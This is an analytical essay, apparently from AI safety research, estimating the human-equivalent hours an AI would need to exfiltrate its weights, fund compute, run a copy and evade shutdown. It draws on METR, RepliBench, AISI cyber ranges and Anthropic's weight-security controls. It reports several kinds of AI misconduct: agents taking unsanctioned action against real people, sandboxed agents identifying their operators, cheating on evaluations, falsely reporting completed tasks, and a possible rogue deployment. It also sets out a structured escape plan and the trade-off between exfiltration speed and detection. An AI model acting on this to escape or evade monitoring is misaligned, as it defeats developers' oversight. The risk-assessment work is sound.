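# How long it would take a skilled human to do what an AI must do to escape its developer and avoid shutdown

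## What escape would involve and how human-equivalent time is measured

In AI safety research, an AI system has escaped when a copy of it runs on computers that its developer does not control and cannot switch off. To escape from inside a company, the system would have to copy itself out of a protected network, find money and computers, get the copy running on those computers, and keep it running while people look for it. Whether a given AI could do all this depends on how hard each step is. A common measure of difficulty is human working time, the number of hours a skilled person would need to do the same thing. An estimate such as forty hours is hard to interpret without knowing who would be doing the work and how often the attempt would succeed.

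### Weights and inference

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. The trained weights contain what the model has learned, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. Running a model is called inference. The computer passes the text so far through a long series of multiplications with the weights to produce the next fragment of a word, adds that fragment to the text, and repeats the process.

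Running a large model is hard because of the sheer number of simple multiplications involved. Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes, or about a trillion weights at two bytes each. In the simplest design, the machine has to read all of them to produce each fragment of text. A fast laptop drive reads perhaps 5 gigabytes a second, so each fragment would take almost seven minutes. Data-centre chips are faster because they keep the weights in very fast memory next to the processor. But an Nvidia H100, for years the standard chip, has only 80 gigabytes of that memory, so the model has to be spread over at least 25 of them, with links fast enough to pass intermediate results back and forth. (These are rough estimates. Newer chips hold several times more, and many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each fragment, which reduces the data read but not the memory needed.) People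 in the field therefore measure inference in chip-hours. For example, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimate that the inference for their experiments took roughly 50,000 H100-hours.

A copied model file does nothing until a person or program loads it onto suitable chips and keeps paying for them. Even then, the model only produces text. To act, it needs surrounding software, called scaffolding, which turns it into an agent. The model writes what to do next, and the scaffolding carries out that command, adds the result to the text, and prompts the model for the next step. The original keeps running at the developer, who can still inspect it or shut it down, so only the copy is out of the developer's reach.

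### The 2023 definition of autonomous replication

Researchers began treating these follow-on abilities as a package in 2023, on the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. (The team became an independent organisation that December, as *The Autonomous Frontier* (2026) recounts, under the name METR, for Model Evaluation and Threat Research.) Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, named the package "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has it to the extent that it can do all of the following without human help:

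- make money, for example by freelance work or cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its own weights and scaffolding on new machines, and improve itself;
- recognise that a strategy is failing and try a different one.

The team deliberately left out exfiltration, which means copying the weights out of the developer's network without permission. They wanted a threshold that would still help to bound the risk after a leak or theft, when the AI might be able to reach the weights anyway. The list also has no separate item for hiding from a search. The definition therefore covers the middle of an escape, and anyone estimating the whole operation has to add the theft before it and survival after it. METR's later analysis of "rogue replication" addresses survival.

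Kinniment and colleagues also tested four agents, built on GPT-4 and Claude, on twelve tasks that they judged easier than a real escape. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to renting a server and retraining a small open model on it. Human overseers marked each run as complete, partially complete or not complete. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In one of the harder runs, which took more than a hundred actions, the agent researched a different person with the target's name and ended up repeatedly clicking the wrong element of a sign-up page.

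Marks like these show that an agent fell short, but not by how much. Measuring the shortfall requires a scale that covers both a two-minute chore and a two-month project, such as the time a human would need for each.

### How METR turns tasks into human hours

Human-equivalent time is the working time a skilled human would need for a task, regardless of how long an AI takes. Kwa and colleagues at METR based their measurement on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest are one-second choices, such as picking which of several files probably contains a password. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and rewriting a trading simulator to run on graphics chips takes eight hours.

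Kwa and colleagues timed over 800 attempts by people, totaling 2,529 hours. On most of the longer tasks, participants worked in the same software environment as the AI agents, with screen and audio recorded, and earned bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than others. Where several people succeeded, the task's length is the geometric mean of their times. For two people, that is the square root of the product, so one hour and four hours average to two hours, compared with two and a half using the ordinary mean. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because people's times tend to differ by a multiple rather than by a fixed number of hours, and because it predicted AI performance better. In a January post on the method's limitations, METR (2026) estimated that switching to the ordinary mean would lengthen the times by only about 25%.

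Next, each AI agent attempts each task about eight times, and a scoring program passes or fails every attempt. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to the fall. If *t* is the human time for the task, the predicted chance of success is

```
p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)
```

where *h* and *β* are the two numbers that the fit supplies for each AI. When *t* equals *h* the fraction comes to one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon: the human-equivalent length of task at which the AI should succeed half the time. The slope *β* governs how quickly success falls off on either side. One can read off a horizon for any other success rate from the same curve, and in the 2025 data the 80% horizons came out roughly five times shorter than the 50% ones.

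Success rates fall more gradually with task length than people tend to assume. Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours, which implies a *β* of about 0.86. The formula predicts success on 88% of one-hour tasks, 36% of twenty-hour tasks and 23% of forty-hour tasks. Such a system would normally fail at some short tasks and complete a few very long ones.

Human-equivalent time is a decent measure for short tasks but a rough one for tasks long enough to matter to an escape. In a March post on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of single human timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Where no usable timing existed, researchers guessed, and METR estimated that 80% of those guesses fall within a factor of four. Most of the longest tasks rely on guesses. When METR (2026) announced an enlarged suite of 228 tasks in January,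 it reported that people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November 2026 update adds far longer tasks, but their lengths are also estimates.

Two known biases affect these estimates in opposite directions. Noise inflates the horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks with the longest measured times tend to be ones whose times were overestimated. Leaving out failed human attempts lowers the horizons. Only 286 of the 558 attempts on the longer tasks succeeded, and a person giving up after six hours is at least some evidence that the task takes more than six. METR had reasons for the omission (contractors often quit because the pay scheme rewarded moving on), but *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026)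 found that counting the failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. I would not assume that the two biases cancel out. A human-equivalent figure for a multi-day task should have error bars of about a factor of three each way, even before adding any uncertainty about AI.

An extra hour of human time does not always add the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data with a flexible curve and found that difficulty for AIs hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily for longer ones. An escape estimate therefore doesn't need to settle whether a small step takes five minutes or twenty-five, but it does need to distinguish carefully between half an hour and five hours.

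### Whose hours?

The people METR timed are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of them from highly ranked universities. They start each task without prior context and with the same instructions as the AI, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor rather than to someone who already knows the project.

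One of METR's internal programs kept crashing while drawing a chart, with an error message about a missing file or folder. An employee who maintained the program fixed it in 5 minutes, while an outside contractor took 81 minutes to fix the same problem. Kwa and colleagues compared employees and contractors on four such fixes and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. AI agents' success rates fit the contractors' times reasonably well but the employees' times badly. For example, AI agents failed in all 30 runs at a fix that took employees under five minutes, which was to write simple comments across ten files.

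If you ask a security engineer at an AI company how long some step of an escape would take, the engineer will probably answer in insider's hours. Comparing that answer with an AI's time horizon makes the AI look more capable than it is, since the horizon is measured in newcomer's hours. I suspect that multiplying the answer by 5 to 18 would overcorrect, because all four fixes took insiders 20 minutes or less, and most of the contractors' extra time presumably went on learning their way around. They only have to do that once, so it takes up a smaller share of a longer job. An AI that has worked in the developer's code for months, with notes it can consult, might also fall somewhere between a newcomer and an insider.

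### Working hours, elapsed time and the chance of success

The chart fix also illustrates three quantities that discussions of AI autonomy often confuse: skilled work time, elapsed time and the chance of success. The skilled work took the insider 5 minutes and the contractor 81. Elapsed time could have been far longer. If the fix had waited overnight for a colleague's approval, it would have taken most of a day, with no extra work for the person who wrote it. The chance of success is separate from both. Across repeated attempts at the fix, OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.875 on METR's quality scale from 0 to 1, and the older GPT-4o averaged 0.35.

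A time horizon combines the first and third of these and leaves out the second. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models manage tasks of about a work week. The week describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long an agent ran. METR explains that agents usually finish several times faster than humans on tasks where they succeed, partly because they take fewer actions. The number of actions is no better a guide than running time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in 22 minutes in which only two changed anything outside the agent's workspace. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person.

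Elapsed time can also overstate the length of a task. A copy that must stay up for 90 days runs for 2,160 hours, but keeping it up is not a 2,160-hour task, because a human administrator might need to do something on only a few of those days. METR also does not add up work that splits into independent pieces, and treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Paying a monthly bill is likewise a short task repeated. Tracking down a fault in a complex system, where each repair reveals the next problem, is a long task, because nobody can divide it among helpers who don't know what has already been done.

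The 50% in a time horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on every attempt. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, did on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a second try helps only with the mixed group. The method also can't measure the high success rates that a delicate operation would need. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost none of them faulty. No such collection exists. Kwa and colleagues add that very few of their tasks punish a single mistake. An agent that breaks something can usually notice, undo it and carry on, whereas the first wrong move during an escape may bring in a security team.

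## Fixing the end state, the starting access and the steps

An estimate of the hours an escape would take depends on three choices made before any measurement: what counts as success, what the AI can already access when it starts, and what kind of worker the estimate assumes. Two people who agree on every fact will still give very different totals if one defines success as a copy that runs overnight and the other as a copy that pays its own bills for months.

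### What counts as success

The easiest end state is a copy that runs outside the developer's systems for one day. Someone still has to get the weights out and load them onto suitable machines, but there is little to maintain or pay for. A 2-terabyte model needs at least 25 H100 chips, or 600 chip-hours for the day. Hiding the copy hardly matters if the developer needs three days to find it.

A copy that supports itself for 90 days needs 54,000 chip-hours, slightly more than Kwa and colleagues estimated for all the inference in their experiments. To pay for them, the copy needs an income or a large sum up front. It also has to keep up with its bills, recover from crashes and avoid being found for three months. Getting the weights out takes the same work as before, and nearly all the added hours of work go into getting money and staying hidden.

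Sustaining a growing population of copies is harder still, though not in every respect. Kinniment and colleagues worried that an escaped system with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies could buy more computers, retrain itself and possibly train more capable successors. In a modest version, the number of copies doubles every 30 days. After 90 days there are eight, and together they have used 126,000 chip-hours, a bit over twice as much as the single copy. Setting up the eighth copy mostly repeats the work of setting up the first, so the hours of skilled human work barely grow. But income also has to double every month, and each new machine is one more thing for investigators to find.

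The same AI may be able to reach one end state but be far from able to reach another. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they lacked the means to make the deployment highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) specifies that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

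A rogue deployment doesn't have to leave the developer's computers, so a small one is easier than even the one-day copy. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so the finding is dated by December 2026. The finding still shows how much the end state matters, because both answers are about the same agents in the same four weeks.

### What the AI can reach at the start

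A model that can only chat cannot run commands, so it would first need a person or a program to act on its behalf. Working hours are a poor measure of this step because the result depends mostly on what somebody else decides to do. An estimate for a chat-only start should probably treat the chance of getting tools as a separate question, and count hours only from when the model gets them.

A coding agent with an ordinary engineer's permissions starts much further along. It can read the company's code and run programs on its machines. It may still lack permission to read the weights, and how much work remains depends on how tightly the developer restricts its own engineers.

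The third starting position is an isolated test environment, often called a sandbox, where an agent has tools but is not supposed to be able to reach anything outside. An agent that starts there must get out before it can take any of the other steps. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, introduced a benchmark for this step, SandboxEscapeBench, in March 2026. Isolation also withholds information from the agent, though less than its designers may intend. In April AISI reported that an agent in one of its own sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who a human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, despite initial countermeasures. Later in the year AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. An estimator should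 therefore check what a particular environment actually blocks, since isolation can vary from one to another.

Small differences in access can remove whole steps. In the 2023 tests, Kinniment and colleagues gave their agents working account credentials for most tasks, because the agents often failed to open accounts with web services. An agent that already has a paid cloud account has fewer steps to complete than one that must open its own, even if their instructions are otherwise identical. If somebody has already leaked or stolen the weights, the estimate should exclude all the work inside the developer's network.

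### One generalist or a team of specialists

Suppose a single skilled engineer has to do everything. The engineer knows some programming, networking and machine learning, and has to learn the rest along the way. The learning adds hours, and the jobs have to be done one at a time. A team of specialists needs fewer hours for each job and can do several at once, but its members have to coordinate.

The level of skill can matter more than the number of people. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, grades cybersecurity tasks by the human experience they require. An apprentice has one to three years of professional experience. A practitioner has three to ten, or specialises in one part of the field, and an expert has at least ten years and deep knowledge of several parts. An apprentice may never finish a task that takes an expert two days, in which case the task has no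 length in apprentice hours. The estimate also depends on which competent people are timed. METR acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI labs, would be faster than the professionals it timed.

An AI resembles the team more than the generalist, because one model has working knowledge of many specialities and several copies can work at the same time. But the comparison doesn't extend to coordination. METR notes that most human projects lasting months involve collaboration, while its own tasks are self-contained and include no back-and-forth with another person. An estimate that includes a human team's meetings and handovers therefore contains hours that a time horizon was not designed to measure, so it is cleaner to count only the work on each step.

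### The reference case

One worked example keeps these choices fixed. A developer holds a model whose weights fill 2 terabytes, and the model works there as a coding agent with an ordinary engineer's permissions. The operation succeeds if a copy runs outside the developer's systems for 90 days, earns enough to cover its costs, and avoids a takedown, meaning any action by the developer, a hosting company or a government that stops it. The time for each step is the number of hours it would take a professional who has several years' experience of that kind of work but is new to this developer's systems, roughly like the newcomers METR timed.

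The 90-day period is arbitrary. It is long enough that recurring bills and a serious investigation matter, and short enough that the copy doesn't need to keep up with newer models.

The operation has six steps. The last column of the table gives working assumptions about retries.

| Step | Finished when | Can the AI try again after failing? |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the weights | The agent can read the complete model | Sometimes; some failures would raise an alarm |
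| Move them out | A complete copy is on outside storage | Probably not |
| Obtain money | Funds cover the coming bills | Usually |
| Obtain computers | Enough suitable chips are available | Usually |
| Get the copy running | The copy produces text and can use tools | Yes |
| Keep it running undetected | 90 days have passed without a takedown | After a crash, yes; after discovery, probably not |

Each step needs a low, a central and a high figure for expert hours. The estimator should choose a central figure that they think is as likely to be too high as too low. Since human timings of multi-day tasks are uncertain by about a factor of three each way, a central figure of 40 hours should come with a range of at least 13 to 120. An estimator who gives a narrower range should have timed several people on a very similar task.

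Elapsed time needs its own column, because waiting for an account to be approved or a large file to transfer adds no work but gives the developer more time to notice.

The last two columns record whether the worker can retry a step and how reliable the worker must be. If a step works half the time and the worker can make five independent attempts, at least one will succeed 97% of the time. Real attempts are seldom that independent, as GPT-5's results showed. Retries can't improve the odds of a one-shot step, where the developer would probably notice a failed attempt and end the operation. METR observes that some tasks, those where reliability is critical and the result is hard to check, are worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. Moving the weights out looks like such a task. The success rate required at each step also rises with the number of steps, because the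 steps' chances of success multiply.

### Total labour and the critical path

The total labour is the sum of the hours for all six steps. The critical path is the longest chain of work that must happen in order, and it limits how fast even an unlimited number of helpers could finish. METR gives the example of a thousand separate one-hour maths problems, which have a total labour of a thousand hours and a critical path of one hour. Another of its examples is searching for needles in a haystack of ten million words. A thousand readers could take ten thousand words each, so the critical path is short even though the total labour is large.

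These round numbers for the six steps are only illustrative. Reaching the weights takes 40 hours, moving them out 10, obtaining money 60, obtaining computers 10, getting the copy running 30 and keeping it running 50, for a total of 200 hours of labour. Some members of a team can obtain money and computers while others work on reaching the weights. The transfer has to wait for both, because it requires access to the weights and a computer to receive them. The critical path is therefore money and computers (70 hours), then the transfer, installation and upkeep (90 hours), for a total of 160 hours.

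If the 60 hours of earning consisted of sixty unrelated one-hour jobs, sixty workers could finish them in an hour. Reaching the weights would then be the slower branch, and the critical path would fall to 130 hours, but total labour would stay at 200 hours. The elapsed time would still exceed 90 days.

The number to compare with a time horizon is the length of the longest piece of work that nobody could usefully divide. For an AI that can run many copies at once, the critical path is more informative than the total, but it can still overstate that length. Ten consecutive jobs of ten hours each, with a clean handover between them, have a critical path of 100 hours, yet no worker faces a task longer than ten hours. If each job depends on everything that went wrong in the previous ones, the ten jobs are one 100-hour task. Finding the way around an unfamiliar network probably contains a long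 indivisible piece, but installing the model on one more machine, once it works on the first, probably doesn't.

### RepliBench

The closest existing breakdown of the steps is AISI's *RepliBench*, a 2025 benchmark. *RepliBench* adapts fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to study accidents. It starts from the event, an AI copying itself across the internet, and lists the capabilities that would require. It then splits each capability into smaller ones until each part can be tested.

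This produced four domains and 20 task families, where a family is a group of similar tasks, often of varying difficulty. The paper, *RepliBench*, counts 86 individual tasks and reports on five models. (AISI's web announcement says 65 tasks in its text and 86 in a figure caption, and mentions seven models, of which it charts the best five.) The domains cover the whole reference case:

| Domain | Steps in the reference case | An example family | Results in 2025 |
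|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Reach the weights; move them out | Copying weights to another server under defences of varying strength | Success against simple defences, difficulty with more realistic ones |
| Obtaining resources | Obtain money; obtain computers | Signing up for a cloud account | Strong at renting machines and making payments, no success at an identity check |
| Replicating onto compute | Get the copy running | Installing a copy that can then install another | Weak |
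| Persistence | Keep it running undetected | Building a control system for a network of machines | Weak |

Every model failed the identity check, which imitated the "know your customer" procedures that financial companies use to confirm who is opening an account. AISI concluded that models would have trouble getting access to ordinary financial services without a human helper, but expected scores to rise substantially as image generation improved. The models had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. They generally did best on tasks with a well-defined interface, such as a cloud company's website, and worst when they had to set up something robust from scratch.

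Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the paper, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when counting only the hardest variants. These scores use a generous measure called pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A family with a pass@10 of exactly 50% could have a single-attempt success rate anywhere from about 7% to 50%. The rate is about 7% if every attempt at every task has the same, independent chance of success, and 50% if the model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Ten attempts may be a fair test for earning money, where a failed attempt does little harm, but the single-attempt rate is the relevant one for moving the weights out.

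AISI simplified the tasks, mostly in ways that make them easier than they would be in the real world. The agents worked in a sandbox, with simulated services replacing real payment processors and cloud companies where possible. The sign-up task included simulated email and text-message checks. In the persistence example, the agent built its control system to a fixed specification. This tests the ability to build the system more than the ability to survive a search, so it is a different kind of test from a 90-day run.

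Other factors lowered scores. Some models reported finishing tasks on which they had taken no action. Others noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue, or skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious. Such failures give little evidence about whether the model could have done the task.

RepliBench's largest simplification is that it scores its tasks separately. Each task begins from a clean and correct state, whereas a real copy would have to use the account it had opened, the money it had earned and the weights it had moved, with all their defects. AISI therefore concludes only that a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate on its own, since one that can do them all might still fail to put them together. Other researchers have since run end-to-end copying experiments.

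### Later scores and the missing hours

Scores rose quickly on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. AISI found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and that by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The 11 evaluations include all four domains, but their scores do not measure performance on the whole benchmark. These scores also cannot be compared with the earlier result of 15 families out of 20, because the later report generally averages success over ten attempts instead of recording whether any attempt succeeded.

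AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers the top five models in the third quarter of 2025, describes the same pattern as before, with models best at obtaining computers and money but struggling to replicate onto those computers and keep access to them. In the reference case, then, models were weakest at the later steps, which matter far more for the 90-day end state than for the one-day copy.

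AISI had not announced newer RepliBench scores on its blog as of 26 October 2026. The 60% almost certainly understates what models can do by December 2026. AISI reported in mid-2026 that agents can solve harder tasks when given more computing power during a test, and its 2025 evaluations did not use the maximum. Models have also become better at completing tasks with several steps. In 2025 AISI found that models rarely managed the second or third stage of a simulated network attack, even when it scored each stage in isolation. By spring 2026 two models had each completed one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish.

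RepliBench's abstract and AISI's announcement give success rates for self-replication tasks but no human completion times. For its software tasks, AISI did have experts estimate how long a person would take. On those estimated to take an hour or more, the best models' success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025.

METR's curve can be used to convert those rates roughly into hours. Suppose one of the two models that passed 60% in summer 2025 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, like GPT-5's, and a slope *β* of 0.86. The formula then gives 60% success on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. This estimate of typical difficulty is fragile because it assumes that AISI's tasks are as hard for an AI as METR tasks that take a person the same time. That assumption may be badly wrong for tasks that involve operating websites. METR found horizons 40 to 100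 times shorter for visual computer use than for software work, so an AI might fail to complete a sign-up form that takes a person five minutes.

Each task in RepliBench would plausibly take a skilled human an hour and a half, but a six-step operation lasting 90 days contains a great many such tasks. A high RepliBench score is therefore compatible with a central estimate of tens or hundreds of human hours for the whole escape. Narrowing that range requires timing skilled people on more similar tasks, starting with copying protected files out of a company's network.

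## Copying the weights out of the developer's network

The closest thing to a timed rehearsal of this theft is an attack on a cyber range, a practice network that imitates a company's. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four sections, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps to take sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups these steps into nine milestones. If the target were a store of model weights instead of a database, the exercise would look a lot like the first step of the reference case. The time needed for the second step, moving 2 terabytes out, can mostly be calculated.

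### How long a person would need

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its ranges, estimates that "The Last Ones" would take a human expert about 14 hours. AISI gave a figure of 20 hours in April 2026, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and repeated it in July. Neither post explains the change, but it hardly matters because both figures are estimates rather than timings. If AISI's estimates are about as accurate as METR's, which are usually within a factor of four, a task estimated at 20 hours could take anywhere from 5 to 80.

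The later steps take longer on average. The best run in the paper completed 22 of the 32 steps, which AISI equates to roughly 6 of the 14 hours. So the first 22 steps average about 16 minutes each and the last ten about 48. An AI that completes two-thirds of the steps has done less than half the work, and it reaches the slow steps when it has been inside the network longest and has the most to lose from an alarm.

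### What AI systems have done on the ranges

In August 2024, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of "The Last Ones" with a budget of 10 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 9.8 steps with the same budget and 16 with ten times the budget. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, so the seven failed ones averaged about 18.

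A later version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, followed by Claude Mythos 5, The Decoder reported.

AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The most recent models in the paper completed fewer than 1.5 steps on average. The first version of Mythos Preview also failed to finish, and it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections rather than on the industrial equipment. The later version finished in 3 of 10 attempts. When AISI announced these results, it did not say how long a human would need to complete "Cooling Tower", so they show progress but don't help estimate the time in human hours.

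AISI built both ranges with weaknesses for the attacker to find. On 1 December 2026, it announced results on a harder range, with stronger security and no planted route, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI took five months to design, build and secure this range, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had led on "The Last Ones" less than five months earlier, failed every time.

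Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. These are the models' running times, and a skilled human would probably need well over 20 hours. A model that did so well on "The Last Ones" made no progress on Zero Energy, and AISI says that the successful models had to do original security research and devise new techniques. Such work would plausibly take a person weeks.

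Even Zero Energy was easier than a real company in some ways. Its machines had automated protection, but no human or AI was there to respond to an alarm. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and had no real users. The goal was administrative control of its research section, which is narrower than getting a huge file out of the network.

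The success counts also need caution because AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Success through a shortcut that exists only because of how somebody set up a test is no evidence that an AI could succeed on a real network. But a real intruder doesn't have to take the intended route, so some of what counts as cheating in an evaluation would count as success in an escape.

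### Why 20 hours may be too low

An attacker on "The Last Ones" doesn't need to avoid detection, because there are no active defenders and no penalty for setting off a security alert. Someone breaking into a real company has to consider before each action whether it will look suspicious to whoever is watching. This adds hours and rules out quick methods that defenders would notice.

An AI that is good at breaking into networks isn't necessarily good at avoiding detection. The security company Irregular tests the two skills separately. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evasion, up from 51%. An estimate based only on intrusion scores would therefore leave out evasion, where models seem to be improving more slowly. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks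 on fully hardened targets.

Mythos Preview's success rate of 6 in 10 may also include runs that would have set off alarms on a monitored network. Its success rate on such a network would probably be lower, and the first failure might prevent another attempt.

The planted weaknesses also help make "The Last Ones" quicker to attack, because the attacker can be sure that a route exists, whereas an intruder in a real network may spend days on a promising lead that goes nowhere. "The Last Ones" has only 20 machines. A frontier AI developer has far more, along with years of old projects and half-documented systems, so an intruder would need longer to find things.

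AISI's ranges also begin after the attacker has got inside. That would be a serious omission for an outside thief, but the agent in the reference case also starts inside, so its estimate needs no added time. Real defences also sometimes fail. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Why it may be too high

A coding agent with an engineer's permissions already has much of the access that an intruder on a cyber range must work to obtain. If a developer's internal controls are loose, an ordinary engineer might be able to read the weights, in which case the agent would need no time to gain access to them.

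The agent may also know the developer's network well. If it can read how the systems fit together, it doesn't have to work that out by trial and error. In mid-2026 AISI had several frontier models examine its own research platform from the inside. The models found a weakness that an attacker could exploit only by chaining five independent steps. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

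Extra access to the network lowers the estimate of human hours because it shortens the job for anyone who has it. Familiarity with the network doesn't change the estimate, which assumes a newcomer, but it makes the AI more likely to succeed than one would expect from the hours alone.

### What stands between an engineer and the weights

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter internal standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025), published with the release, gives an unusually detailed account of the company's protections, including more than 100 new security controls.

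An employee who needs to read the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires after a limited period. Writing the request takes minutes, but approval depends on another person, so it needs its own probability, as does a chat-only model's chance of getting tools.

Other controls make exploring risky. Anthropic logs security events centrally, generates alerts for unusual activity and maintains decoys to expose intruders. Looking in the wrong place can end the operation, so the reference case treats only some failures on the way to the weights as harmless.

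Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security to withstand criminal groups, corporate spies and "basic" insiders, but not state attackers who target the company specifically or "sophisticated" insiders. Insiders count as sophisticated if they have standing access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access, and as basic otherwise. An agent with an ordinary engineer's permissions could be either, depending on whether the developer lets ordinary engineers request access. The definitions were written for people, so a developer applying them to its own agents would have to decide which kind each agent is.

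In the estimate below, moderate security means roughly this kind of protection: separate approval for access to the weights, monitoring that produces alerts, and some limit on outgoing data, but no physically separate network. (The think tank RAND has a five-level scale that draws finer distinctions.)

### Moving 2 terabytes

Once the agent can read the weights, it has to get a complete copy out. The transfer time is the file size divided by the connection speed. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits a second, which data-centre connections commonly reach, the transfer takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. At 100 megabits a second, about the speed of a decent home connection, it takes 44 hours. At 1 megabit a second, it takes 185 days, which is twice as long as the copy then has to survive outside.

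Waiting for the transfer to finish takes no skill. Someone has to prepare the transfer, start it and check that the copy is complete, and those jobs are much the same at any speed. A very slow transfer also needs some tending, since connections drop and machines restart. Ten minutes of attention a day would come to about 31 hours over 185 days, but this would be a short task repeated daily rather than one long task.

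The wait adds exposure. Suppose that the chance of somebody noticing the transfer is 1% on any given day, whatever its speed:

| Speed | Time to move 2 terabytes | Share moved in the first hour | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | All of it | Over 99.9% |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 2.3% | 98% |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 0.02% | 16% |

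The daily risk of detection would have to be below about 1 in 1,800 for the thief to have a 90% chance of getting through the 185 days. A fixed daily risk of 1% is unrealistic, because heavy traffic is easier to notice than light traffic, but it shows the effect of time alone. Slowing the connection by a factor of a hundred gives the developer's security team a hundred times as long to notice the theft, but barely changes how much skilled work the thief must do.

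Egress bandwidth controls, as Anthropic calls them, limit how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold the weights. Anthropic describes them as a way to turn the enormous size of model weights into an advantage. Most secrets worth stealing, such as a password or a customer list, are small enough to leave in a fraction of a second at almost any speed, so the controls do little to protect them. When unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone may be taking the weights, security systems can block the traffic.

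Anthropic called its 2025 controls preliminary. It expected to reach limits low enough that even a thief who had compromised much of the rest of its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. It also said that weights might eventually have to move to networks with no outside connection. Strict limits interfere with ordinary work, which is partly why a company would tighten them gradually. Anthropic reports that setting limits had the benefit of forcing it to learn where its data was going.

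### How fast the developer notices

A limit helps only if it makes the transfer take longer than the developer needs to notice and stop it. An incident at AISI in July 2026, in which agents under test acted against real people and organisations, gives an idea of how long noticing and stopping can take. The unsanctioned activity ran from 25 to 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

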